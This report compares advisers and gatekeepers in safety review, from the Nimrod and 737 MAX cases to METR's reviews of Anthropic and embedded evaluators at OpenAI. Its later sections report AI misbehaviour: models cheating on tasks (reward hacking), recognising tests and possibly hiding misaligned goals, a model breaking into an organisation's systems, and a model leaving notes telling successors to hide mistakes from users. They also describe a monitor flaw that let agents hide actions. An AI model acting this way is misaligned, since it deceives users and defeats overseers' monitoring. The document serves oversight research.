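The person who authorises a safety case has to answer for it if it turns out to be wrong. DE&S (2022), the MOD's equipment and support organisation, gives named individuals a letter of delegation that makes them the final signatory for safety cases and safety certificates. They can take advice and get the regulator's approval, but according to the MOD's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), neither transfers the project's responsibility for safety to the adviser or the regulator. The experts' agreement is therefore evidence for a decision that the authorising official still has to make.

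### How the Nimrod's adviser came to sign

The Nimrod safety case had an author, an independent adviser and an authorising official, and all three failed. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and the MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report* describes how the government created QinetiQ in 2001 by splitting up its defence research agency, whose job was to give the MOD independent advice.

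For decades, the aircraft had a duct carrying air at about 400 degrees through a bay where leaking fuel could reach it. Designers had fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989, which gave fuel another way into the bay. BAE Systems listed the fire risk as Hazard H73 but left it "open" and "unclassified". It left 40 per cent of its hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. The project team later classified H73 as "tolerable".

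These findings come from Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), whose executive summary appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He concluded that proper care with the safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft and the deaths of the 14 people on board.

The case also contained claims that anyone familiar with the aircraft could have corrected. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several:

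- The authors relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the bay. There wasn't one.
- They wrote that the hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting. Crews routinely used it throughout the flight.
- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006, operational aircraft were leaking about once a fortnight.

An auditor who checked only the process might have found nothing wrong with any of these entries, but an assessor who inspected the bay would have noticed that it had no fire suppression system.

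QinetiQ did neither job properly. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that its work was complete and, Haddon-Cave found, deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ's representative had not been adequately briefed and asked no searching questions. QinetiQ later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave recalled that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

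Nobody had settled what QinetiQ's signature should mean. *Challenges for MoD ISAs* (David, 2012), a presentation for safety professionals, explains that QinetiQ filled the post of "ISA", which can stand for independent safety auditor, assessor or adviser. It had no formal appointment as auditor and in practice was an adviser. Citing the Review, David adds that there was tension between QinetiQ and the project team, and that QinetiQ was anxious to stay on good terms with the team and not lose business. An adviser worried about losing business has a reason to sign and no clear duty to refuse.

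Once QinetiQ had signed, the file looked as though an independent expert had checked it. The project team, which did have the power to withhold authorisation, had not read the reports carefully either. It had left the task to a fairly junior person with little supervision, and Haddon-Cave wrote that the team "outsourced its thinking". Each organisation could point to the involvement of the others. The file had three sets of signatures, but nobody outside BAE Systems had examined the work closely enough to notice that most of the important part was missing.

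Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes both companies' responses to the Review. BAE Systems said that nobody will ever finally determine the cause of the accident, and QinetiQ promised to learn from the Review. Uncertainty about where the fuel came from doesn't excuse QinetiQ's sign-off, because QinetiQ could not have known what the reports contained about any hazard.

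### The adviser whom nobody heeded

Like QinetiQ, a team from the RAF's flight safety inspectorate acted as an adviser. In July 1998 it warned about low staffing, declining experience and the hazards of keeping an old fleet flying with shrinking resources, but it had no power to ground aircraft. Officials at a meeting that September dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thought the warnings had proved very accurate, and he heard many of the same worries when he visited the Nimrods' base ten years later.

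The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the MOD's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent and removed a senior level of officers from the chain that delegated responsibility for airworthiness. The head of the Nimrod project team, who was left with less supervision, told the inquiry that he had at times felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the team leader's failures, but he did not excuse them.

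The 1998 inspectors reported candidly, but their report had no effect. QinetiQ's review had an effect only because people trusted a check that QinetiQ had not made. A veto for QinetiQ in 2004 would have changed little, since it had no objection to raise, but a veto for the 1998 inspectors might have made their report much harder to dismiss.

### From "safety cases" to "risk cases"

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that their authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He wanted one short document for each type of aircraft, ship or vehicle, backed by a single register of risks. The armed forces or their regulator would write the document instead of paying a contractor to do it, and the people who operated and maintained the equipment would have a major part in it. The AI researchers who use the term "risk case" mean something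 different, a case against the system.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the regulator own the risk case. This would protect against careless contractors, but it would also make the roles of author and gatekeeper less distinct, and a regulator that helps to write a case is badly placed to reject it.

Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009) welcomed the MOD's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority. The new name for safety cases did not last, and the MOD still uses the term "safety case" in its 2024 guidance. Under that guidance, the project owns the document, but a contractor will often develop and maintain it. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator the MOD set up after the Review, has also found that too many aircraft safety cases were stores of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim.

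The MOD did more to clarify the adviser's role. DE&S (2011) tells project teams to avoid the abbreviation "ISA" and to write down the auditor's duties, ideally before placing the contract. The auditor has no executive authority but must raise serious concerns, even about matters outside the contract, and take unresolved ones to higher authorities. The auditor may offer general advice, such as which standards apply, but may not tell the team how to fix a particular gap in its argument, because an auditor who designed the fix would have an interest in finding that it worked.

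The 2024 guidance also makes advice harder to ignore, although the adviser still can't stop the project. An official who rejects independent advice has to explain why in writing, with evidence. If advisers keep raising the same safety concern and the official keeps discounting it, someone more senior has to endorse the written justification.

### A gatekeeper that relied on the applicant

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had full power to refuse to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but approved it in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

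The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, and US law lets it delegate much of the work to manufacturers. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives examined the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

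Meanwhile, after flight tests, Boeing raised the limit on how far its MCAS software could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had incomplete information about the system. The panel thought that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded special scrutiny of it.

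The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure.

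As a gatekeeper, the FAA had the legal power to refuse approval, but its decision on MCAS rested largely on what the applicant had chosen to tell it. That power was of little use if the FAA didn't know of a reason to refuse.

American certification had also included delegation for decades while flying became extremely safe, so the MAX doesn't show that delegation always fails. Congress kept delegation when it changed the law in December 2020, but the FAA may no longer delegate certain safety findings until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Those assumptions were one of the main things Boeing got wrong on the MAX.

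### How often do gatekeepers overrule their advisers?

The best figures on how often a decision-maker overrules its advisers come from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a committee of outside experts for a non-binding vote on whether to approve a drug. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, cite two earlier studies, which found that the agency acted against its advisers 22 per cent of the time between 2008 and 2015, and 28 per cent of the time in decisions on new drugs between 1997 and 2006. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings, and the FDA followed the committee's recommendation in 75 of them, or 85 per cent.

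The rate of agreement doesn't show how much the committee influenced the FDA, which may have intended to approve many of these drugs before it asked for advice. The rate also doesn't distinguish between refusing a drug that the advisers liked and approving one that they didn't, though the two matter very differently for safety.

Daval and colleagues studied 409 FDA advisory committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of this and other research, reports their finding that the FDA approved drugs more often than its advisers recommended, particularly after negative votes. When it approved a drug that a committee had earlier voted against, it usually did so without consulting the committee again. It also sought outside advice less often over time. The review suggests that the FDA uses committees partly to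 give its decisions public legitimacy, and avoids them when it expects embarrassment. This is plausible, though the agency may also have had new trial results that made a second meeting seem unnecessary.

The FDA's advisers could not stop it from approving the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In November 2020, ten members of its advisory committee voted that the main favourable trial was not enough to show that the drug worked, one was uncertain, and none voted in favour. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three committee members resigned. Because the law requires these meetings to be public, anyone could see that the FDA had overruled its advisers. A private report to a developer would put much less pressure on the person who ignored it.

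These figures probably overstate how much an AI developer would heed its advisers. The FDA does not sell the drugs it approves, while a developer that acts on an objection may lose months of revenue. The figures also cover only drugs on which the agency chose to seek advice, so they can't show how it would have responded to advice it didn't want.

### What a veto is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the power to refuse can add. Suppose developers want to release 100 systems, 10 of which have a serious fault. A reviewer examines them all, objects to 6 of the faulty ones and wrongly objects to 9 of the 90 sound ones. A reviewer with a veto holds back all 15, so 4 of the 85 released systems are faulty. An equally skilled adviser raises the same 15 objections, but the result depends on how many the developers heed.

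| Arrangement | Systems released | Faulty systems released | Share of releases that are faulty | Sound systems held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| Adviser, half of objections heeded | 92.5 | 7 | 7.6% | 4.5 |
| Adviser, 85% of objections heeded | 87.25 | 4.9 | 5.6% | 7.65 |
| Gatekeeper with a veto | 85 | 4 | 4.7% | 9 |

An adviser whose clients usually listen achieves most of what a gatekeeper does. In this example, the gatekeeper's veto stops six faulty systems but also blocks nine sound ones. A developer who ignores an objection picked at random will therefore be right 60 per cent of the time, so developers can easily and sincerely believe that reviewers are too cautious.

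The table assumes that developers heed objections at random, which is unlikely. Developers who know their systems well and want to get it right might heed all six correct objections and, on average, only 1.5 of the mistaken ones. They would then release 92.5 systems, 4 of them faulty (4.3 per cent), which is slightly better than the veto achieves, and they would hold back far fewer sound systems. Now suppose that real faults are expensive to fix and developers heed only the objections that are cheap to address. If all 7.5 of the objections they heed are mistaken, they release 92.5 systems, including all 10 faulty ones (10.8 per cent), which is worse than having no review.

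A reviewer's veto is most valuable when the developer has strong reasons to ignore important objections, so the case for a veto depends more on the developer than on the reviewer.

The value of a veto also depends on the gatekeeper's willingness to use it. If pressure not to delay releases leads a gatekeeper to suppress half of its objections, it lets through 7 faulty systems among 92.5 released, the same as an adviser whose client ignores half. An outsider who saw only the approvals might never know, because the suppressed objections were never recorded, whereas an adviser's objections are on paper even when the client rejects them.

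None of this helps with a fault that nobody can detect beforehand. Suppose 5 per cent of the sound systems and 5 per cent of the faulty ones also have a hidden fault that no reviewer would notice. The veto removes 15 systems for other reasons, but about 5 per cent of the remaining 85 still have the hidden fault. For an unforeseen failure, it matters far more whether someone can restrict or withdraw the system after release, and how quickly they do it.

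The 737 MAX is another example. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash. Instead, it reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have around 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. By then the agency knew about the fault and had both the power and a reason to act. The second crash came on 10 March 2019, more than four months after the first. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

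### Do advisers speak more freely than gatekeepers?

An adviser can report a doubt without proving it, as the DeepMind reviewers did throughout their report. If a negative verdict from them had automatically stopped a release, they would probably have felt obliged to leave out any doubt they didn't have the evidence to defend in a dispute. A developer may also show more of its early, embarrassing results to someone who can't use them to block a product.

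The Nimrod case weakens this argument. QinetiQ had no veto and still did not speak freely, because it depended on its client for payment. That dependence can also push auditors to be more critical. David reports that the MOD has since ended some auditors' contracts because it did not think they were challenging enough. Advice can also fail to preserve partial doubt. The FDA's committees usually vote, so their members' reservations can be reduced to a count such as eight to five.

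Gatekeepers are better placed than advisers to demand information. An adviser may know exactly what to ask for and still never get it. The DeepMind reviewers, for example, had to work around missing documents that they could not require DeepMind to produce. A regulator can refuse to look at an application until the documents arrive, although the FAA's experience shows that a regulator with this power may still not know what to ask for.

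The more serious objection to gatekeepers is that they have to turn doubt into a yes or a no. An official who signs when 80 per cent convinced gives the same approval as one who is 99 per cent convinced. Most people outside the process see only the approval, and may take it to mean that no doubt remained.

Approval can also be conditional. The MOD lets a project pass a milestone with "caveats", such as a limit on how people may use the equipment until more evidence arrives. The official has to consider how users will learn of the limits, who will enforce them, whether they create new hazards, and whether several of them could interact badly. The MOD warns against rushing these decisions to meet a deadline. Caveats let the gatekeeper's decision reflect some of the adviser's doubt, provided somebody checks that people obey them. But an official under pressure could also use caveats to approve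 something they should have refused.

### Using both roles in nuclear licensing

In Britain's nuclear industry, one group advises the operator and another gives approval, and the operator must tell the gatekeeper when it rejects advice. The operator holds the site licence, is responsible for safety, and writes the safety case. Assessors who had no part in writing the case examine whether its conclusions are right. DE&S notes that military nuclear projects copy this practice and keep the assessment of results separate from the audit of process, whereas other MOD projects often combine the two.

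The operator must also consult a nuclear safety committee that includes at least one person independent of its operations. This is one of the 36 standard conditions that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches to every site licence. The committee only advises, so its members can raise doubts without taking on the regulator's job. But the operator must inform ONR and give reasons if it intends to reject any of the committee's advice.

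ONR is the gatekeeper. It can require the operator to get ONR's consent before important steps, including restarting a reactor after a periodic shutdown, and it can order the operator to shut a reactor down. Like the FAA, it can't read everything, so it examines samples and relies on the operator's own assessors for much of the rest. Unlike in the FAA's system, those assessors advise the operator and do not approve anything in ONR's name.

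The graphite cores at Hunterston B, a power station in Scotland, tested this arrangement. In March 2018 the operator, EDF Energy, shut down one of the two reactors for an inspection and found more cracks in its core than expected. EDF had to produce a new safety case before it could restart the reactor. In August 2020 ONR consented to about six months of generation, after which EDF would have to make its case again. The time limit let ONR accept the argument for the cracks that EDF could measure and predict without accepting it for the core's later condition.

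It is hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to this arrangement. Britain has few reactors, serious accidents are rare anywhere, and the operators also benefit from decades of engineering experience. Graphite cracking was also a known failure mode that inspectors could look for. ONR could leave a reactor idle for more than two years because the reactor would be essentially the same machine at the end of the wait, whereas a frontier AI model would have been out of date long before then.

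## What have outside reviewers of frontier AI companies changed?

Most outside reviewers of frontier AI companies give advice and have no power to block a release. Their influence therefore depends on how the company responds, including whether it corrects a document, repairs a safeguard or holds back a model.

The nonprofit METR published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026, and explained how Anthropic's text changed during each review.

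### Three reviews of Anthropic

The table compares three METR reviews: *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Sabotage here means a misaligned model acting on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe.

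| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claim | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose a very low risk of sabotage | Claude Opus 4.6 poses a very low risk of sabotage | Opus 4.6 and weaker models pose a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research |
| Non-public access | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, one employee interview | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Survey questions, monitoring results and an internal review, plus material from March |
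| Main objection | The model might hide bad motives without reasoning about them in writing | The model may recognise the tests, and there is little evidence on the limits of its abilities | A survey of 16 staff can't support the conclusion |
| METR's verdict | Agrees | Agrees, but would be less confident without weeks of public use | Agrees, but finds the evidence inadequate |
| Effect of Anthropic's revisions | 23 issues fell to 12 | METR removed 8 issues | METR removed 2 issues, expecting a correction |

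METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion every time, but its reasons for agreeing came less and less from Anthropic's own evidence.

### A wrong answer on a checklist

The first review took about ten weeks. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in ways that would make its chain of thought look misleadingly innocent. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing about it.

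Anthropic answered that there had been a negligible amount of this training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nobody has suggested that the first answer was dishonest. The company hadn't checked closely enough until METR asked.

METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR privately contact them and other employees. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a very small check on a company of that size, but the method was good because the employee had not seen the company's answers.

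METR could not carry out some other checks, such as directly verifying Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model. It did read the passages that Anthropic wanted to remove from the public version, and said that the redactions were reasonable and clearly marked. Only a reviewer with access to the removed passages can judge whether it was reasonable to remove them.

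### Suspecting misbehaviour that nobody had found

By March 2026 METR was less comfortable. Its own tests had found misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. In tests of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for the previous model. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its test software and how it detected cheating. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs.

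None of this misbehaviour was close to catastrophic, but because the assessment had missed it, METR (2026) said that Opus 4.6 might also be misbehaving in similar ways that nobody had noticed. METR also expected the model to recognise many of Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, and said it was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

The summer's events fit this suspicion. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits had not revealed how severe its models' recklessness could become. But the incidents it traced to recklessness involved newer models, and a suspicion as broad as METR's was likely to prove right in some form.

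METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of ability. This is reasonable evidence about what the model could do, since somebody would probably have noticed and reported a spectacular new ability, but it is weaker evidence about rare or hidden behaviour. A Claude model had already broken into a real organisation's systems in January, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August. That happened in a test rather than in public use, so METR's statement was not wrong, but it shows that a serious incident can go undiscovered for months.

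A company also can't use this evidence when deciding whether to release a model, because it doesn't exist until people are using the model.

Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, some because of explanations Anthropic gave privately. In one private explanation, Anthropic told METR that Anthropic's tests of covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the score but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had problems nobody had caught.

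### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

The May review was about a different danger, that AI could speed up dangerous work by automating research. Anthropic used AI research as its early proxy for other fields. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous ability, so those tests could no longer show its limits, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

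Three employees said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic asked these five to clarify their answers, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR had several objections to the survey:

- The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have counted as evidence that the risk was very low.
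- The title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use the answers to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold.
- Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, who may have felt pressure to change them.
- METR's earlier experiments with programmers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

It also found a gap in the argument. An AI that ran every experiment while people chose the research direction could speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating research.

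The review also found a mistake in the count. In March, METR had written that all five employees changed their answers after the follow-up. METR later learned from additional documents that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted the missing answer as a no. METR wrote its updated review expecting Anthropic to correct this.

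In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) said it would "likely disagree" that the risk was very low if it had to rely solely on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own test results and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any important field of research. Examples of the model's mistakes that Anthropic shared privately also helped, but METR still thought outside evidence was necessary.

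A reader who sees only that METR "agrees" with Anthropic would miss that Anthropic's evidence failed to establish its claim, even though the claim seems to have been right. A similarly unsupported claim about the next model may be wrong. METR's conclusion covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and METR notes that it does not cover Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the March and May reviews, which METR wants future agreements to remove. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if one was never published. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and its checks led to only one change, in March, when METR reworded a minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

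### Looking inside the companies

Reviewing a document is of limited use if the company has not noticed the problem, so METR has also tested internal systems. According to METR, a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The assessment window closed in mid-March, about four months before the attack on Hugging Face.

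METR and Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who worked with an escort on OpenAI's premises and computers. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The groups announced this in October, but it concerned the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system during the exercise.

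OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions. Anthropic had let METR disclose any redactions to METR's reviews. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in production, but the evaluators have not checked this.

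### Six days on site after the Hugging Face breach

Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit carried out a separate, rushed inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days at OpenAI at first and were then invited back twice, for a total of six days. The publication's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of the inquiry's limits comes largely from the investigators themselves.

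The agents had left far more records than three people could read, so the investigators had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents. They warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. He added that the field lacks good ways to understand what AI systems are doing when many work together.

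In Anthropic's auditing game with saboteur models, the automated summary left out evidence that a person found in the individual transcripts. The same could have happened here, with many more records. An AI agent asked to look for known kinds of misconduct may also miss a kind that nobody has described to it. The inquiry is therefore good evidence for what it found, but weaker evidence that there was nothing else to find.

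METR's count of the communicating agents is now the usual measure of the incident's size. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators, credits METR with revealing the incident's scale.

### From a pledge to four agreements

An embedded evaluator is a third-party assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in such evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

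Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum, which also publishes a standard for outside evaluations, sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them or give them significant other business, and no payment depends on the findings.
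2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only to protect a few critical interests, and only within a time limit.
4. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on funding even if they produce some.
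5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. The exceptions protect the data of customers and other outsiders.

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is normal in computer security, where early publication could help an attacker. It makes less sense when an assessor finds that a safety argument is weak, since no attacker can exploit that.

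OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table covers the new agreements and METR's earlier exercise with Redwood. For the agreements, it uses details from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026).

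| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, July to August 2026 | Monitoring of internal agents | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | Escorted on site; OpenAI could redact the public summary without the evaluators saying so |
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Relevant code and training data, reasoning records, unfinished versions of models | Agreed models, periods and questions; staff whom OpenAI selects; OpenAI may redact supporting evidence |
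| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, records of its behaviour, monitoring records | One training run; still discussing the scope of a second assessment, of the monitors |
| Transluce, six weeks | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Only those tests; a study of release decisions may follow in 2027 |
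| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Goodfire's role differs from the others'. Its specialists will help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour during training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. That work could be very useful, but an organisation that helps fix a model is badly placed to judge it independently.

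### Testing one claim at a time

Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Strong tests do not provoke them into doing so.
3. They have not tried to do so during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about doing so, somebody could detect it.

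This is a small safety case, and Apollo will report on it in two parts. To check the first claim, an evaluator has to find out whether training rewarded subversion, which requires records of what the model did and how it was scored. Developers seldom share these records. The question already matters in practice, because OpenAI has found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during its training that told future versions to hide mistakes and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

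The third claim also depends on the fourth. Apollo may search the records of internal use and find no attempted subversion, but that is weak evidence that none occurred if the reasoning behind an attempt would have been undetectable.

When evaluators test a specific claim, they know which evidence to ask for, and readers can see exactly what the verdict covers. OpenAI has argued that useful evaluation reports should state which claim they were designed to test. Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess.

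But a model can fail badly while all four claims remain true. For example, a model can be reckless, as Claude Mythos 5 was, without trying to undermine its developer's controls. The four claims also don't cover failures by people, such as the one at OpenAI in June, when staff saw a warning and let the evaluation continue.

METR's agreement gives it more freedom to look for unforeseen failures. It may set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and OpenAI wants it to look for failures that existing tests and monitors missed. METR found the cheating by Opus 4.6 in this way, through its own measurements rather than by checking a claim in Anthropic's report. The agreement still covers only one run, so METR could miss a failure that depends on how the finished model is used.

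ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as hoping that assessors will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". The four agreements make this more likely than four agreements identical to Apollo's would. An evaluator hired to check a list should still have the right to report a serious problem that isn't on it and to have someone follow it up.

### Does OpenAI give evaluators employee-level access?

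By most accounts, outside reviewers have not changed frontier AI companies so far. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo may suggest people to talk to, but OpenAI approves them. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its researchers have to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

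Apollo's researchers can publish what employees tell them only if they establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, though it has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce because Apollo can't read the withheld material to check OpenAI's reason.

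The evaluators have asked for more access. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent assessment, and Apollo calls the pilot a first step towards broader rights. In its October proposal, METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the proposal. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity two months before Transluce accepted OpenAI's terms.

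OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, according to a Reuters report that CNA cites. The worry is legitimate because the same few organisations assess several competitors.

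Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of partners, noting that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. He also thought it plainly fell short of what Altman had promised. Both judgements seem fair. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. The new agreements let outsiders see much more of how a model came to behave as it does.

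The evaluators' lack of access to Slack and to unapproved staff matters because companies lose track of what they know, as OpenAI did with the agents' message board. An evaluator who could search internal messages might have found an early mention of the board without knowing whom to ask.

TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, believe permanently embedded outsiders could have prevented the breach. They may be right, but an evaluator who spotted the June alert could not have overruled the staff on call and would have had to persuade them to act on it.

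### Three dismissals

By then, some of the people best placed to help outside evaluators had lost their jobs. On 1 October OpenAI told reporters that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety.

The researchers think they were fired for their safety work. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Balesni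 he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

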